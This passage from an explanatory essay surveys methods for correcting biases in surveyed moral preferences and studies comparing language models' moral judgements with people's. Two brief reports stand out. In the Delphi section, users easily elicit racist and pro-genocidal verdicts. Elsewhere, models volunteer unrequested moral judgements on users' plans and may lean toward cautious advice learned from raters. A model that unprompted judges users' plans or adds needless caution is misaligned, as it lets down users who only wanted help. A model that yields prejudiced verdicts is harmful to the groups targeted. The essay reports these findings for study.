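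Removing an attribute does not remove others that correlate with it. A postal code, for example, can indicate race and wealth. Even time on the waiting list, which nearly everyone accepts, can favour people whose better doctors diagnosed them earlier. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest checking whether, for example, black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney, and adjusting the program if they do not. This check requires a record of patients' race, even if the program does not use it.

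It is hard to decide which patients count as "otherwise alike" for this check. If black patients have spent less time on the waiting list because they were diagnosed late, comparing only patients with equal waiting times will hide that disadvantage, while comparing patients with equally advanced disease would reveal it. Choosing between these comparisons requires deciding which inequalities a kidney exchange should make up for, and the barred list does not settle that.

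Barring an attribute works best when people widely agree that it should never count. It works poorly for drinking, because the program would also lose whatever drinking legitimately predicts about a patient's prospects. It would be better to replace drinking with a doctor's estimate of how much the patient would benefit from a transplant. This would satisfy people who care about benefit, but it would deliberately overrule those who care about responsibility.

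### Informing people and asking again

Some preferences rest on mistaken beliefs, and researchers can try to correct the belief instead of the preference. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take this idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Researchers tested Marshall's claim in 1976 and found support for it.

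For kidney allocation, researchers would give different groups no information, a little, a moderate amount or a lot, and compare their choices. If the choices differ, and respondents agree that the added information is relevant, the informed answers probably represent their values better. Researchers could then estimate how far ignorance had shifted the uninformed answers.

A similar experiment could look for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine attributes. If a respondent gives obesity a lot of weight when there are nine attributes but none when there are three, they may have felt overwhelmed and relied on a familiar attribute. They may also have had a sensible reason to care about obesity only in combination with one of the added attributes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

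How well this approach works depends on which facts respondents are given. A leaflet about liver damage and a leaflet about the causes of addiction could both be accurate yet push respondents in opposite directions. The experiment with fake assessments also shows that people may change their choices after hearing something that contains no information. Researchers therefore need to show that the facts themselves changed people's minds. They could have people on different sides of the question agree on the leaflet beforehand, and give a control group a leaflet of the same length on an irrelevant topic.

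### Predicting what people would think under better conditions

Researchers cannot inform and re-interview everyone before every decision, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would have a program predict the answers people would give. They describe a surgeon whom the hospital wakes at three in the morning because a kidney has become available. The surgeon has a few minutes to pick a patient, is groggy, has no time to read the charts and presumably likes some patients more than others. The program would learn from the surgeon's choices in hundreds of earlier comparisons and predict what the surgeon would say if informed, clear-headed and impartial.

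The proposal draws on a version of ideal observer theory that treats the reactions of an informed, rational and impartial judge as evidence of what is right or wrong. The researchers compare this to how linguists distinguish a speaker's knowledge of a language from slips of the tongue. The program begins with attributes that the public considers relevant, which the researchers edit for clarity and test on new participants. It then learns how a surgeon weighs these attributes. Finally, it adjusts its predictions for the measured effects of ignorance, confusion and bias.

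The surgeon would still decide. If the program's recommendation matched the surgeon's first thought, the surgeon would have reason to be more confident, and if it didn't, reason to reflect or call a colleague. This modest role makes errors less dangerous, although a tired surgeon may be inclined to accept any recommendation.

The last step is the weakest because separate corrections may not add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is how often respondents choose the lighter drinker of two patients:

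| | Lighter drinker described first | Lighter drinker described second |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed respondents | 70% | 50% |
| Informed respondents | 55% | 55% |

One team studies the effect of order among uninformed people. It finds that support for the lighter drinker averages 60% across both orders, so the 70% measured in the first order is 10 points too high. Another team studies the effect of information using only the first order, and finds that the 70% is 15 points too high. A program that subtracts both corrections predicts 45% support, which means a majority for the heavy drinker. But 55% of informed people favour the lighter drinker in either order. Order doesn't affect people who know the facts, so the 15-point correction already removes the order effect, and the program corrects for it twice.

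Researchers can avoid this by testing the corrections together, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they have not tested all of their suggestions. They claim only that researchers could in principle collect the necessary information.

### Asking people who do not know their own position

Bias from self-interest needs a different remedy. Rawls proposed that people choose principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in that society. People who do not know whether they are rich or poor cannot favour either group out of self-interest.

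Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. An AI assistant could help. Participants chose between two principles for it: help the worst-off members, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people who already had the best fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards. (The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people.)

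Choosing behind the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off in four of the five studies. It multiplied the odds of this choice by 9.3 in the first study, which was small, and by 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest. If half of the informed participants would help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 means about 72% would do so behind the veil. There was no significant effect in the fifth study, which showed the results of each principle in bar charts labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", without describing the principles in words. Participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the others.

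The researchers then moved participants to a random new field and asked which principle they would choose next time. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now gain more from the other principle. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen to maximise the harvest. When that principle stopped benefiting them, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others stayed with it.

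This is encouraging evidence that people behind the veil of ignorance choose out of a commitment to fairness rather than as a gamble. Participants' explanations support this, since whether they mentioned fairness predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. However, they gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to their principle.

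The veil of ignorance cannot correct a prejudice that does not depend on self-interest. Someone who wrongly believes that life in a wheelchair is miserable will rank wheelchair users low even when imagining that they might be one. The veil also leaves open how people should choose. Rawls expected people behind it to protect the worst-off, whereas the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall return. Finally, researchers can ask healthy 30-year-olds in a kidney survey to imagine that they might be any of the patients, but these respondents still know their own age. The car users who answered as "observers" illustrate this problem.

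### Turning answers into rules that people can inspect

Citizens and legislators can criticise a rule such as "save whoever is crossing legally" more easily than a list of 23 weights. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) therefore extract explicit rules from people's answers. Experts choose the conflicting duties and write the dilemmas, the public answers them, and a program searches for a rule that fits the answers.

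The program scores each action by how far it fulfils or violates each duty, then looks for the differences in scores that determine which action is better. For example, if a patient refuses to take medicine, a robot caregiver must decide whether to notify a doctor. Depending on the training cases, the program might learn that the robot should do so if this prevents at least one unit of harm, or if it secures at least two units of benefit and reduces the patient's autonomy by no more than one unit. Under this rule, the robot should otherwise respect the refusal.

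They then applied the method to 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, with about 15,500 answers from roughly 1,200 people. Each dilemma set two people against one, men against women, and pedestrians crossing legally against jaywalkers. In all 16, the majority spared those crossing legally, even when that meant killing two children to save one. Awad and colleagues took this to imply a policy of sparing pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't.

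The rules the program produced are less clear. One version includes conditions about the number of men, women and children, although legality alone explains every majority choice. The other version, meant to be easier to read, seems to contain a mistake. The table for this step lists invented answers from an earlier demonstration instead of the majority's real ones, and the printed rule permits both options in some of the dilemmas. Repeating the step with the real answers gives a rule that requires sparing the pedestrians who are crossing legally. The mistake is a good reason for people to check extracted rules before installing them.

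Checking would also show how little the public had been asked. No dilemma had more than three people in it, so nobody was asked whether obeying a traffic signal should outweigh ten lives. No dilemma had pedestrians crossing legally on both sides, either. Awad and colleagues admit that experts' choice of attributes is debatable and often biased, and can greatly affect the outcome. They suggest letting citizens help choose the attributes, with experts screening the result, but leave the details to later work.

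Extracting the rule behind people's answers reveals a bias but does not remove it. Someone still has to read the rule and object to it, as Jaques objected to the idea of a death penalty for jaywalking.

### Testing preferences against several moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues combine several of these corrections in a procedure called collective reflective equilibrium in practice (CREP). It adapts reflective equilibrium, a method that grew out of Rawls's work, in which a person adjusts moral principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. CREP uses the public's judgements instead of one person's, and it leaves the moral theories unchanged because its purpose is to find a policy that can be justified despite disagreement, not to discover the true theory.

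Researchers first discard answers that change with the order or wording of the questions, make sure that respondents understand the dilemma and have time to think, and check that the sample represents the population. They also compare people's answers with their behaviour. Savulescu and colleagues mention surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. They suggest using smaller studies of behaviour to "correct" large surveys.

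People often act against their own moral judgement because they are frightened, short of money or under pressure, so a gap between what they say and what they do does not show that their answers were wrong. In a survey about what ought to happen, it is better to use behaviour to prompt further questions than to correct people's answers.

The surviving preferences then go through two stages of deliberation. Where feasible, members of the public first discuss them in citizens' juries or assemblies, which can reveal the reasons behind people's answers. Policymakers then compare the preferences with several moral theories, with help from ethicists, lawyers, scientists and the people most affected. They act as representatives of the public rather than following their own intuitions. Each theory that is consistent with a preference adds to its support. If a preference conflicts with all or most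 reasonable theories, the policymakers should dismiss it, however popular it is.

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate this with three theories: a strict egalitarian reading of Immanuel Kant's ethics, which forbids trading some people's lives for others'; utilitarianism; and a simplified version of Rawls's contractualism, which asks what you would choose if you might turn out to be anyone in the dilemma.

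| Public preference | Strict egalitarian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Rejects | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Rejects | Supports | Supports for large differences | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Dismiss |
| Save people without disabilities | Rejects | Depends on well-being | May support for very severe disability | Needs evidence and deliberation |

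Nearly all of the public agree with two theories on the number of lives, and the egalitarian alternative of tossing a coin has very few supporters. For age, the size of the difference may matter. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about scarce intensive care for newborns, found that people favoured the infant who would live longer when the difference was large, but tended to toss a coin when it was small, such as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

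Whether a utilitarian should ignore sex when choosing whom to save depends on how large a difference in life expectancy must be to matter. Women live several years longer than men on average, which gives someone who counts future years a slight reason to favour saving women. Savulescu and colleagues treat the expected value of men's and women's lives as broadly equal. This is consistent with ignoring small differences in age, but the theories agree about sex only once someone has decided which differences are small.

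Whether to follow people's preferences about disability depends partly on facts about disabled people's well-being. Respondents in the lifeboat survey consistently favoured infants without disabilities, even over infants with mild ones. But most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and many disabled people report being very satisfied with their lives. If the preference rests on underestimating disabled people's well-being, a utilitarian has no reason to follow it. Savulescu and colleagues think very severe conditions, such as permanent unconsciousness, may still be relevant.

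CREP has no formula for cases in which a widespread preference agrees with some theories and conflicts with others. It suggests giving more weight to theories that reflect the public's views, but this restores some of the influence of popularity, which the theories were supposed to check. The theories are also less independent than they look. CREP cites a psychological study in which choices behind a veil of ignorance often matched utilitarian ones. If so, agreement between utilitarians and contractualists is closer to one source of support than two. Adding another theory related to utilitarianism would make the consensus look stronger without adding a new reason.

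They also screen the Moral Machine's data rather leniently, concluding that the preferences are probably robust because demographic differences were small and people who read descriptions answered like people who saw pictures. Neither check could detect the effect of leaving out an option to treat people equally. In Bigman and Gray's studies, leaving out that option greatly changed the answers about sex, fitness and status.

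CREP is more promising for the drinking question than a simple vote. *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, 2026) compares it with a referendum on whether personal responsibility for health should affect treatment. A referendum produces only a yes or a no, whereas researchers using CREP can ask people under what conditions responsibility should count, collect their reasons and screen those reasons for prejudice. They might find, for example, that most people would penalise only patients who kept drinking after a warning and an offer of treatment. Policymakers would still have to decide whether that view is right, and the theories would still conflict.

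### Corrections made by law

Germany has corrected some preferences by prohibiting cars from acting on them. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry declared any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, strictly prohibited in unavoidable accidents. This entirely or largely rules out the preferences for the young, women, the fit and people of high status, which are four of the Moral Machine's nine preferences.

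The commission could only recommend its rule, but in 2021 the German parliament put a similar one into the Road Traffic Act. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that ranks human life above animals and property. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The act does not explicitly address whether the system may take into account how many people are in danger.

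The commission was less decisive about other conflicts. It said that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. According to Awad and colleagues, an explanation of the guidelines added that the driver's well-being could not come last either. Awad and colleagues propose using public preferences to fill such gaps, and suggest that "spare the legal" could support protecting the driver when the other people are breaking the law. This use of the rule would be questionable because the 16 dilemmas behind it compared groups of pedestrians with each other and did not test how much risk a passenger may impose on a jaywalker.

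A legal ban is public, and citizens can campaign to change it. It also applies whatever the survey results, which protects minorities from a hostile majority. But it removes distinctions that careful people might defend, such as the one between a child and someone of 90. A ban on using personal characteristics can also be undermined by proxies. A car that relies on pedestrians jumping out of the way could put slow walkers at greater risk without estimating anyone's age, so regulators would need to examine whom the cars endanger in practice.

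Surveys remain useful after such a law passes. *How does the method change what we measure*, a comparison of virtual reality with written dilemmas, notes that this kind of research can show where people's intuitions conflict with regulations. A legislature can then explain or reconsider an unpopular rule.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

Every method so far relies on somebody's view of what should not influence a moral judgement. A critic can therefore say that "correcting bias" means replacing the public's values with the researcher's. If researchers delete the preference for lighter drinkers because they disapprove of blaming patients, they have used their control of the software to settle a moral disagreement in their own favour.

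Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they apply people's own standards, not an outsider's. Nearly everyone accepts that ignorance, confusion and prejudice spoil moral judgements, and people accuse their opponents of all three. If a respondent says that race should not matter but makes choices that favour one race, those choices are mistaken by the respondent's own standard.

This argument is convincing for race, and for influences like word order that nobody wants to defend. It is weaker for some other items on their list. They count favouritism towards family and friends as a bias, but many people regard loyalty to their family as a duty. Whether favouritism is a bias may depend on the role of whoever is deciding. Someone can think that a mother should put her own child first and that a public kidney exchange must not show such favouritism. The view about the exchange is a very plausible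 moral claim about public institutions, but applying it goes beyond correcting people by their own standards unless the respondents accept it too.

CREP offers a different protection, because one person's theory is not enough to reject a preference. Someone still has to choose the theories, and Savulescu and colleagues prefer those that moral philosophers have taken seriously after decades of debate over the principles most common among the public. They acknowledge that relying on theories with no connection to the public's views would make the policy less legitimate. CREP therefore reduces the influence of any one researcher but leaves moral philosophers as a group with a good deal of it.

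The critic's objection does not show that machines should follow raw answers, because no set of answers is neutral. The survey's designers chose the wording, the pictures, the attributes and whether to allow a coin toss, and leaving the results alone preserves the effects of those choices. The objection does support reporting some changes differently from others. Researchers should call the removal of an influence a correction only when respondents themselves reject that influence. If respondents stand by it, removing it is a moral decision, and whoever makes it should say so and give reasons.

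### How to tell whether a correction worked

A medical diagnosis is easier to check than a correction to people's moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, observe that a good decision in diagnostic imaging finds cancer if and only if the patient has it. No scan can show how much a patient's drinking ought to count, but researchers can still test whether a correction does what they claim.

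One way to test a correction is to check whether the irrelevant influence still affects the result. After a correction for viewpoint, the answers people gave as passengers should lead to the same policy as the answers people gave as pedestrians. Passing this test is not enough, since a program that always tossed a coin would pass too. The correction should also preserve the preferences people endorse on reflection, such as saving more lives.

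Researchers could test predictions of idealised judgement more directly. They could record a surgeon's choice at three in the morning and the program's prediction of what the surgeon would choose under better conditions. Some days later, they could show the rested surgeon the full charts, without revealing either answer, and ask again. The program improves on the surgeon's night-time choices if its predictions match the rested surgeon's answers more often. Because people sometimes change their answers to hard cases for no reason, the researchers would have to repeat this over many cases and ask the rested surgeon more than once.

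Researchers could also show respondents the corrected model and ask whether it represents their values better than the original. But the fake assessments suggest that people may accept any description of themselves that a computer produces, so their approval shouldn't be taken at face value. A fair test would show some respondents a model of someone else's values. If respondents accept a stranger's values as readily as their own, their approval is not evidence that the corrected model represents them better.

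Agreement is better evidence when it lasts, particularly if it goes against the person's own interests. The participants who still wanted to help the worst-off after moving to a better field passed a mild version of this test. A stronger test would be to pay them according to their second choice and ask again a month later.

These tests can identify a preference for lighter drinkers that comes from contempt or a mistaken belief about medicine, but they give no grounds for dismissing a preference that passes them. Suppose respondents know the medical facts, have heard from recovering alcoholics, give the same answer however the question is worded, and still think that patients who ignored repeated warnings should wait longer. A kidney exchange may have good reasons not to follow this preference, such as the difficulty of knowing how much control an addicted person had. But it would then be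 disagreeing with the public about responsibility, and it should defend that disagreement openly instead of recording it as the removal of a bias.

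## Language models and human moral judgements

People now ask moral questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answers follow a pattern, although nobody fitted these models to a survey of moral dilemmas. The models acquire their moral preferences in training, mostly as a by-product of learning other things.

### Where a model's moral preferences come from

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the two main stages of training a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Those documents contain many moral judgements, so the model learns which judgements usually go with which acts, and it also learns the documents' prejudices.

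Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, and the developers adjust the language model to produce replies that score highly. The scores are usually converted into predictions with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which was also used to turn the kidney choices into scores. If two replies score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater picks the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This probability is 73% if the first reply scores 1 point higher and 88% if it scores 2 points higher.

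In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model makes many of the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make, picking the reply that better fits a written principle. Under one principle, it picks the reply least likely to strike a non-Western audience as harmful or offensive.

The mathematics can therefore be the same as in the kidney survey, but the data are different. Freedman and colleagues chose three attributes and varied them independently, so anyone can look up how much drinking counted. A rater compares two whole replies that may differ in tone, length, accuracy and moral content at once. We can't tell from the choice which difference mattered, and the training has no separate weight for each moral consideration. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters to consider whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless, then combined everything into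 a single score. If raters like replies that sound cautious, a model could learn to recommend caution in moral dilemmas too.

Models also express moral views that users didn't ask for, so someone who only wanted help with a plan may have it judged as well. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, gave six models statements of intention, such as "I've decided to leave my partner". The models often replied with praise or criticism, and largely agreed about which acts deserved it.

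### Delphi

Delphi was an early project that trained a language model directly on moral judgements. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and visitors could type in a situation and get a short verdict. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues took a model already trained to answer common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Most of these judgements came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

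Delphi was designed to match human moral judgements, and it handled changes of context fairly well. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations held back from training, its answers agreed with the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because the test situations came from the same collection as its training data. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers included some examples in its instructions.

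Visitors soon found answers that crowdworkers would not have defended. A critique published by the Carnegie Council reports that Delphi classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and classed it as unacceptable only when the amount was $15 billion. People also easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. The website had a disclaimer within days, and visitors later had to accept terms and conditions before asking a question.

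Jiang and colleagues measured some of this prejudice themselves. They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, the highest rate. When the researchers reworded the sentences to say that people *should* have each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect the is-ought gap in the training data, with Delphi answering about how the world is rather than how it ought to be.

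The researchers concluded that learning from people's judgements needs to be constrained by moral principles. They tried two ways of adding these principles. In one, they collected new judgements on the kinds of question Delphi had got wrong, which roughly halved its errors on human rights. In the other, a program broke a situation such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs" into parts, gathered Delphi's verdict on each part, added ten general rules such as "do not kill", and looked for the overall verdict that conflicted least with all of these verdicts and rules. Both methods move from matching people's judgements towards correcting Delphi's answers, so the researchers have to decide which answers need correcting, a role that Delphi's original design had tried to minimise.

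### How closely models match people on kidneys

Later researchers gave general-purpose models the same dilemmas that people had answered. *Who Gets the Kidney?* covers nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered McElfresh and colleagues' kidney-patient comparisons 60 times.

When two patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally sided with the human majority. They did so less reliably when the patients differed in number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. The models differed more from people when attributes conflicted. On the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey, every model agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two, but in the middle many models put light drinking ahead of youth, while people put youth first. Both DeepSeek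 models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the other attributes, whereas most people do not treat any attribute as absolute.

The models also did well on the easy pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study but badly on the hard ones, where most models often chose the patient that most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. A hospital that tested a model only on obvious cases would miss these differences.

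Models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the basic comparisons, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, and rewording that option as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" changed little. This uniformity is not always a fault, since an ordinary majority vote also gives the same result every time. But a surgeon who gets the same confident answer from a model on every attempt can't tell from those answers that a sixth of the public might disagree.

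The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, continuing their training on a small, specialised set of examples. They used 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested the models on each person's last ten. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% when a patient had to be chosen, and from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was allowed.

That is a large gain from very little data, but a simple decision tree fitted to the same answers scored 78% and 64%. For patients described by three numbers, a language model seems to add little except an ability to read the question. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because people disagree and the model had no information about whose answer it was predicting. The fine-tuned models flipped coins fairly often, but usually in the wrong cases. More than 60% of those flips came where the person had chosen a patient,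 and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Moral Machine dilemmas

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), the largest comparison of this kind, tested 52 models on Moral Machine dilemmas. Most models judged 10,000 or 50,000 accidents each. The researchers calculated the same nine effects as the original experiment. The table gives approximate figures for two families of OpenAI models. A negative number means the opposite preference.

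| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal crossing over jaywalking | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's preferences mostly ran in the same direction as people's but were much stronger. It spared the larger group about 95% of the time (an effect of 0.9), while people did so a little over 80% of the time. Its preference for women was also several times as strong as people's, and is one of the preferences that most people reject when they can choose equal treatment.

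Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned the opposite way from people, tending to spare passengers over pedestrians and people of lower status over people of higher status. Among open models, larger ones were closer to people's preferences, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), but a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). If a manufacturer built a car around one version of a model, a software update could reverse whether the car favoured passengers or pedestrians.

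Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, doubt whether such studies measure moral preferences. They found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand. The 52-model study also used "Case 1" and "Case 2". If the program assigns the cases at random, a habit of picking Case 1 cannot create a preference for women, but it can make every preference look weaker than it is. Labels alone therefore cannot easily explain the very strong preferences in the table, but an effect close to zero is much less informative, because this habit could be hiding a stronger preference.

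### Whose judgements people prefer

A model can differ from people and still give answers that people find convincing. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models for yes-or-no judgements, with short justifications, on 60 scenarios. New participants then guessed whether each answer came from a person or a machine and said whether they agreed with it.

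Participants correctly identified the source of the answers 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. They agreed more with the human answers in scenarios without a moral problem, but more with the machine's in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as the footbridge case. Only the newer model's advantage in those dilemmas was statistically significant.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may value deliberate reasoning when the stakes are high. A simpler explanation is that people agree more often with a model that consistently gives the majority view than with a randomly chosen person. The newer model's answers were less favourable to these sacrifices than people's were, and they varied very little. Suppose that 70% of people think pushing is wrong and the model always calls it wrong. A participant will then agree with the model 70% of the time, but with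 a randomly chosen person only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Participants also agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whatever the true source. This could reflect prejudice against AI, but participants were guessing at the source, and some may have attributed an answer to a machine because they disliked it. The models date from 2022, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current models, but agreement is still difficult to interpret.

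### Biases that models exaggerate

Some human biases are stronger in language models than in people, which suggests that the models do not simply copy human judgements. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In the others, which set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting.

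The researchers also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. The models' advice could therefore depend on whether a question asked about doing something or about not doing it. For example, a model could answer "no" both to a user who asks whether to move out and to one who asks whether to stay. The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas, which 404 Media describes as modelled on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

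Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. If so, the biases come mainly from the stage at which developers try to make models behave well, rather than from the moral opinions in the original training documents.

### Taking the yes-no bias apart

A model that keeps answering "no" may be rejecting the proposal, avoiding the word "yes", or picking whichever option is listed last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most tested at several levels of reasoning.

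The method starts with two questions about an act, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". A model that supports the act should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Huang takes the proportion of answers to the first question that support the act and subtracts the same proportion for the second. A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed first.

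Huang then reversed the printed order. The score is the effect of the word "yes" plus the effect of position when "yes" comes first, and the word effect minus the position effect when "no" comes first. Half the sum of the two scores therefore gives the effect of the word, and half the difference gives the effect of position. For Sonnet 4.5 these were −0.70 and −0.21, so the model mostly avoided the word "yes" and, to a lesser extent, whichever answer came first.

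GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no test, scoring −0.08. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. The ordinary test can miss this bias because a tendency to avoid the word "yes" can cancel a tendency to affirm. More reasoning reduced the bias measured with neutral labels to +0.22 but left Luna's score on the ordinary test almost unchanged.

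All of these effects are largest when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a formula in which θ is the model's support for an act, *m* is the push from the wording, and *s* is smaller for more decisive models:

P(support) = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ ± m)/s))

Suppose that *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3. If θ is 0, the model answers in support 66% of the time with one wording and 34% with the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 97% and 88%. On a test made up of easy dilemmas, such a model would therefore seem almost unaffected by wording. People's answers about kidney patients were also least stable in close cases, but no one has shown that their answers shifted in a consistent direction, whereas a model's wording bias shifts its answers the same way for every user.

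The study also shows that a model can have a fairly stable position on a dilemma that a yes-or-no question fails to bring out. When Huang let the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the answers, 97.5% of the answers clearly favoured one course. The two families of classifier never assigned a clear answer to opposite sides. The results also correlated well with numerical ratings collected separately (0.87 for the typical model). These findings concern the yes-no bias, and Huang did not test whether free-form answers would also reduce the omission bias.

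### Whether a model could correct people

Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed hoped that AI would be impartial about who gets a kidney, as they themselves were not. A language model has no friends on the waiting list and does not get tired. But it can still have faults, and everyone who consults it is exposed to the same faults, so they do not average out as individual surgeons' lapses can.

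The two biases that Cheung and colleagues found call for different responses. Nobody defends giving opposite advice because a question contains "oppose" instead of "approve", so removing that effect is a correction. The omission bias is less clearly a mistake, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a similar point about mental shortcuts, which often serve people well, so anyone who removes shortcuts from a model has to decide which ones to keep.

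Researchers can question a model a million times without tiring it or teaching it the purpose of the experiment, which makes its biases much easier to find than a person's. It is less clear that a model could predict what a particular surgeon would decide under better conditions, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, showing models a few of a person's decisions was not enough to recover that person's actual preferences, let alone idealised ones.

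For now, it seems safer to use a model to find relevant considerations than to reach a verdict. PsyPost quotes Maier's advice not to rely on models uncritically, since their answers can look compelling on the surface. A user can at least ask the question both ways and be suspicious if the advice changes.

### Asking the public how models should behave

Developers have also asked the public what rules models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers kept principles that had support across different groups of voters, and used them to train a model by Anthropic's usual method. About half of the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The resulting model showed less social bias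 on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's list, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

This approach applies the matching aim to principles instead of cases. It produces rules that people can read and argue about, but the voters may not like how a model applies them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards a constitution written by the public, and they object that this one included only Americans.

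OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

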